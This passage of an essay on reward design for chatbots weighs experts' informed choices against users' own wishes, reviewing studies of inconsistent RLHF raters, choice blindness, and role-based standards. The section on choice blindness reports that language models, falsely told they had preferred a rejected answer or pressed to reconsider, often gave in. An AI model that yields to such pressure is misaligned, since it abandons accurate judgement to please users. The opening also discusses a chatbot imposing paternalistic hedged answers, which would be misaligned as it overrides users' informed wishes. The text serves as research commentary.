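A user may ask for a confident answer and get a hedged one because the developer trained the chatbot on what doctors choose. The developer could say that the user would choose the hedged answer herself if she knew more. Infante and colleagues observe that such arguments make paternalism easier to accept, because they present interference as help with the person's own aims. They contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to do so, but the child is not mistaken in wanting something that really is pleasant.

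One defence is that the developer can't avoid influencing people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make this argument about a cafeteria, where customers take more of whatever the director displays prominently. She has to display something prominently, so she may as well choose what is good for them. A developer likewise has to train on some reward, and labels from misinformed raters are not neutral. It follows that the developer must choose a reward, but not that experts' tastes should decide it.

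Correcting a false claim is the easiest case to defend. A patient who learns that antibiotics don't act on viruses can still ask her doctor for them. Overriding her wishes about something she understands is much harder to justify, even if most informed people would disagree with her.

Harsanyi would let a patient's own considered judgment settle whether to keep taking an addictive painkiller, and he presumes that most patients in severe pain would continue. Freud, who as a doctor knew what strong painkillers did, refused them during his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly. A system that learned the majority's informed choice and pressed it on Freud would have served him badly.

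A developer should treat the corrected reward as a default for users who haven't said what they want, or whose request depends on a false belief. Someone who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds and still wants one-line answers should get them.

### Raters who may have no preference

The correction assumes that raters have an underlying preference that misinformation has distorted. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels express no settled preference. The paper compares ratings that the same person gave to very similar material in two public datasets. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the similar pairs in PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and in 36% of those in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

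In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no preference to report, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone's rating of a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

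PluriHarms includes few close matches, so the researchers used seven pairs of requests. In three of the pairs, the two requests meant the same thing in different words. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

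That is a large effect, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates every request at 100 is consistent, so strict raters may look reliable just because they are strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering would not correct shared misinformation, because a rater who is sure that antibiotics cure colds will choose the wrong answer every time.

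### Choices that people don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for choice blindness, psychologists' term for failing to notice that one's choice has been reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained ten of their choices. In four of those ten cases, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

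Language models were not dependable replacements. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always noticed, but some seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice, but 52% of the time when it had given only the choice. Open pressure was far more effective. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

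The human result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it seems, because the swap came after the choice, and ordinary labelling records the choice itself. People may have had good reasons for picking an answer and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts it was, or noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Stronger evidence is that these participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

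Wu also swapped some labels at random to measure how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Swapping 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16% were swapped. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this change, which matters because the sophisticated-shopper approach depends on the gaps.

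Experts' own choices may be more consistent than paid labels, since experts know the subject and live with the result. Neither study tested this. Showing experts some pairs twice, in a different order, would be an easy way to test it.

### Standards for a role

If preferences are this unstable, a developer could instead aim for AI systems that follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences doesn't capture those reasons and values. They describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive.

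A standard for medical assistants might require true claims, honesty about uncertainty, and instructions that the person asking can follow. It would favour B over A because A is false, no matter how many people choose A. It would also favour H for an ordinary parent and G for a doctor, a distinction that could not be drawn from doctors' own choices.

However, people can be misinformed about standards too. If everyone at the negotiation believed that antibiotics cure colds, they might agree that a good assistant recommends them. Somebody still has to supply the facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach therefore still needs evidence from experts' choices, which can help show whether an answer meets a standard that other people have set.

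### Questions of fact and questions of value

Informed choice is a strong guide when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. For example, doctors and patients both want the cold to end, and experienced programmers and beginners both want the code to run. In these cases, the expert's choice reflects facts that the other person doesn't know and would want to know.

Expertise gives much less authority over the aim itself. A vet may know better than most people what a pig can feel, but that doesn't make her the judge of whether eating pork is wrong. *Facts and values* (Railton, 2003) covers only what is good for a person or group, and leaves moral and aesthetic value aside. A developer who used experts' choices to settle moral questions would be going well beyond what the paper covers.

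Many answers combine factual claims with value judgments. An oncologist can tell a patient how likely a treatment is to prolong her life and what the side effects are, but the patient has to decide whether the extra months are worth it. A developer could use oncologists' choices to correct the chatbot's claims about the odds, and let its recommendation depend on what the patient says she cares about.

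The same division applies to the antibiotics example. Suppose everybody values correctness at 1.3, and B's hedging lowers its value by 0.3 for doctors and 0.6 for patients. Doctors then favour B by 1, and informed patients by 0.7. The developer can learn the 1.3 by having doctors compare answers that differ only in whether they are true. It has to learn the 0.6 from patients, by having them compare hedged and plain versions of a correct answer on a subject they already understand.
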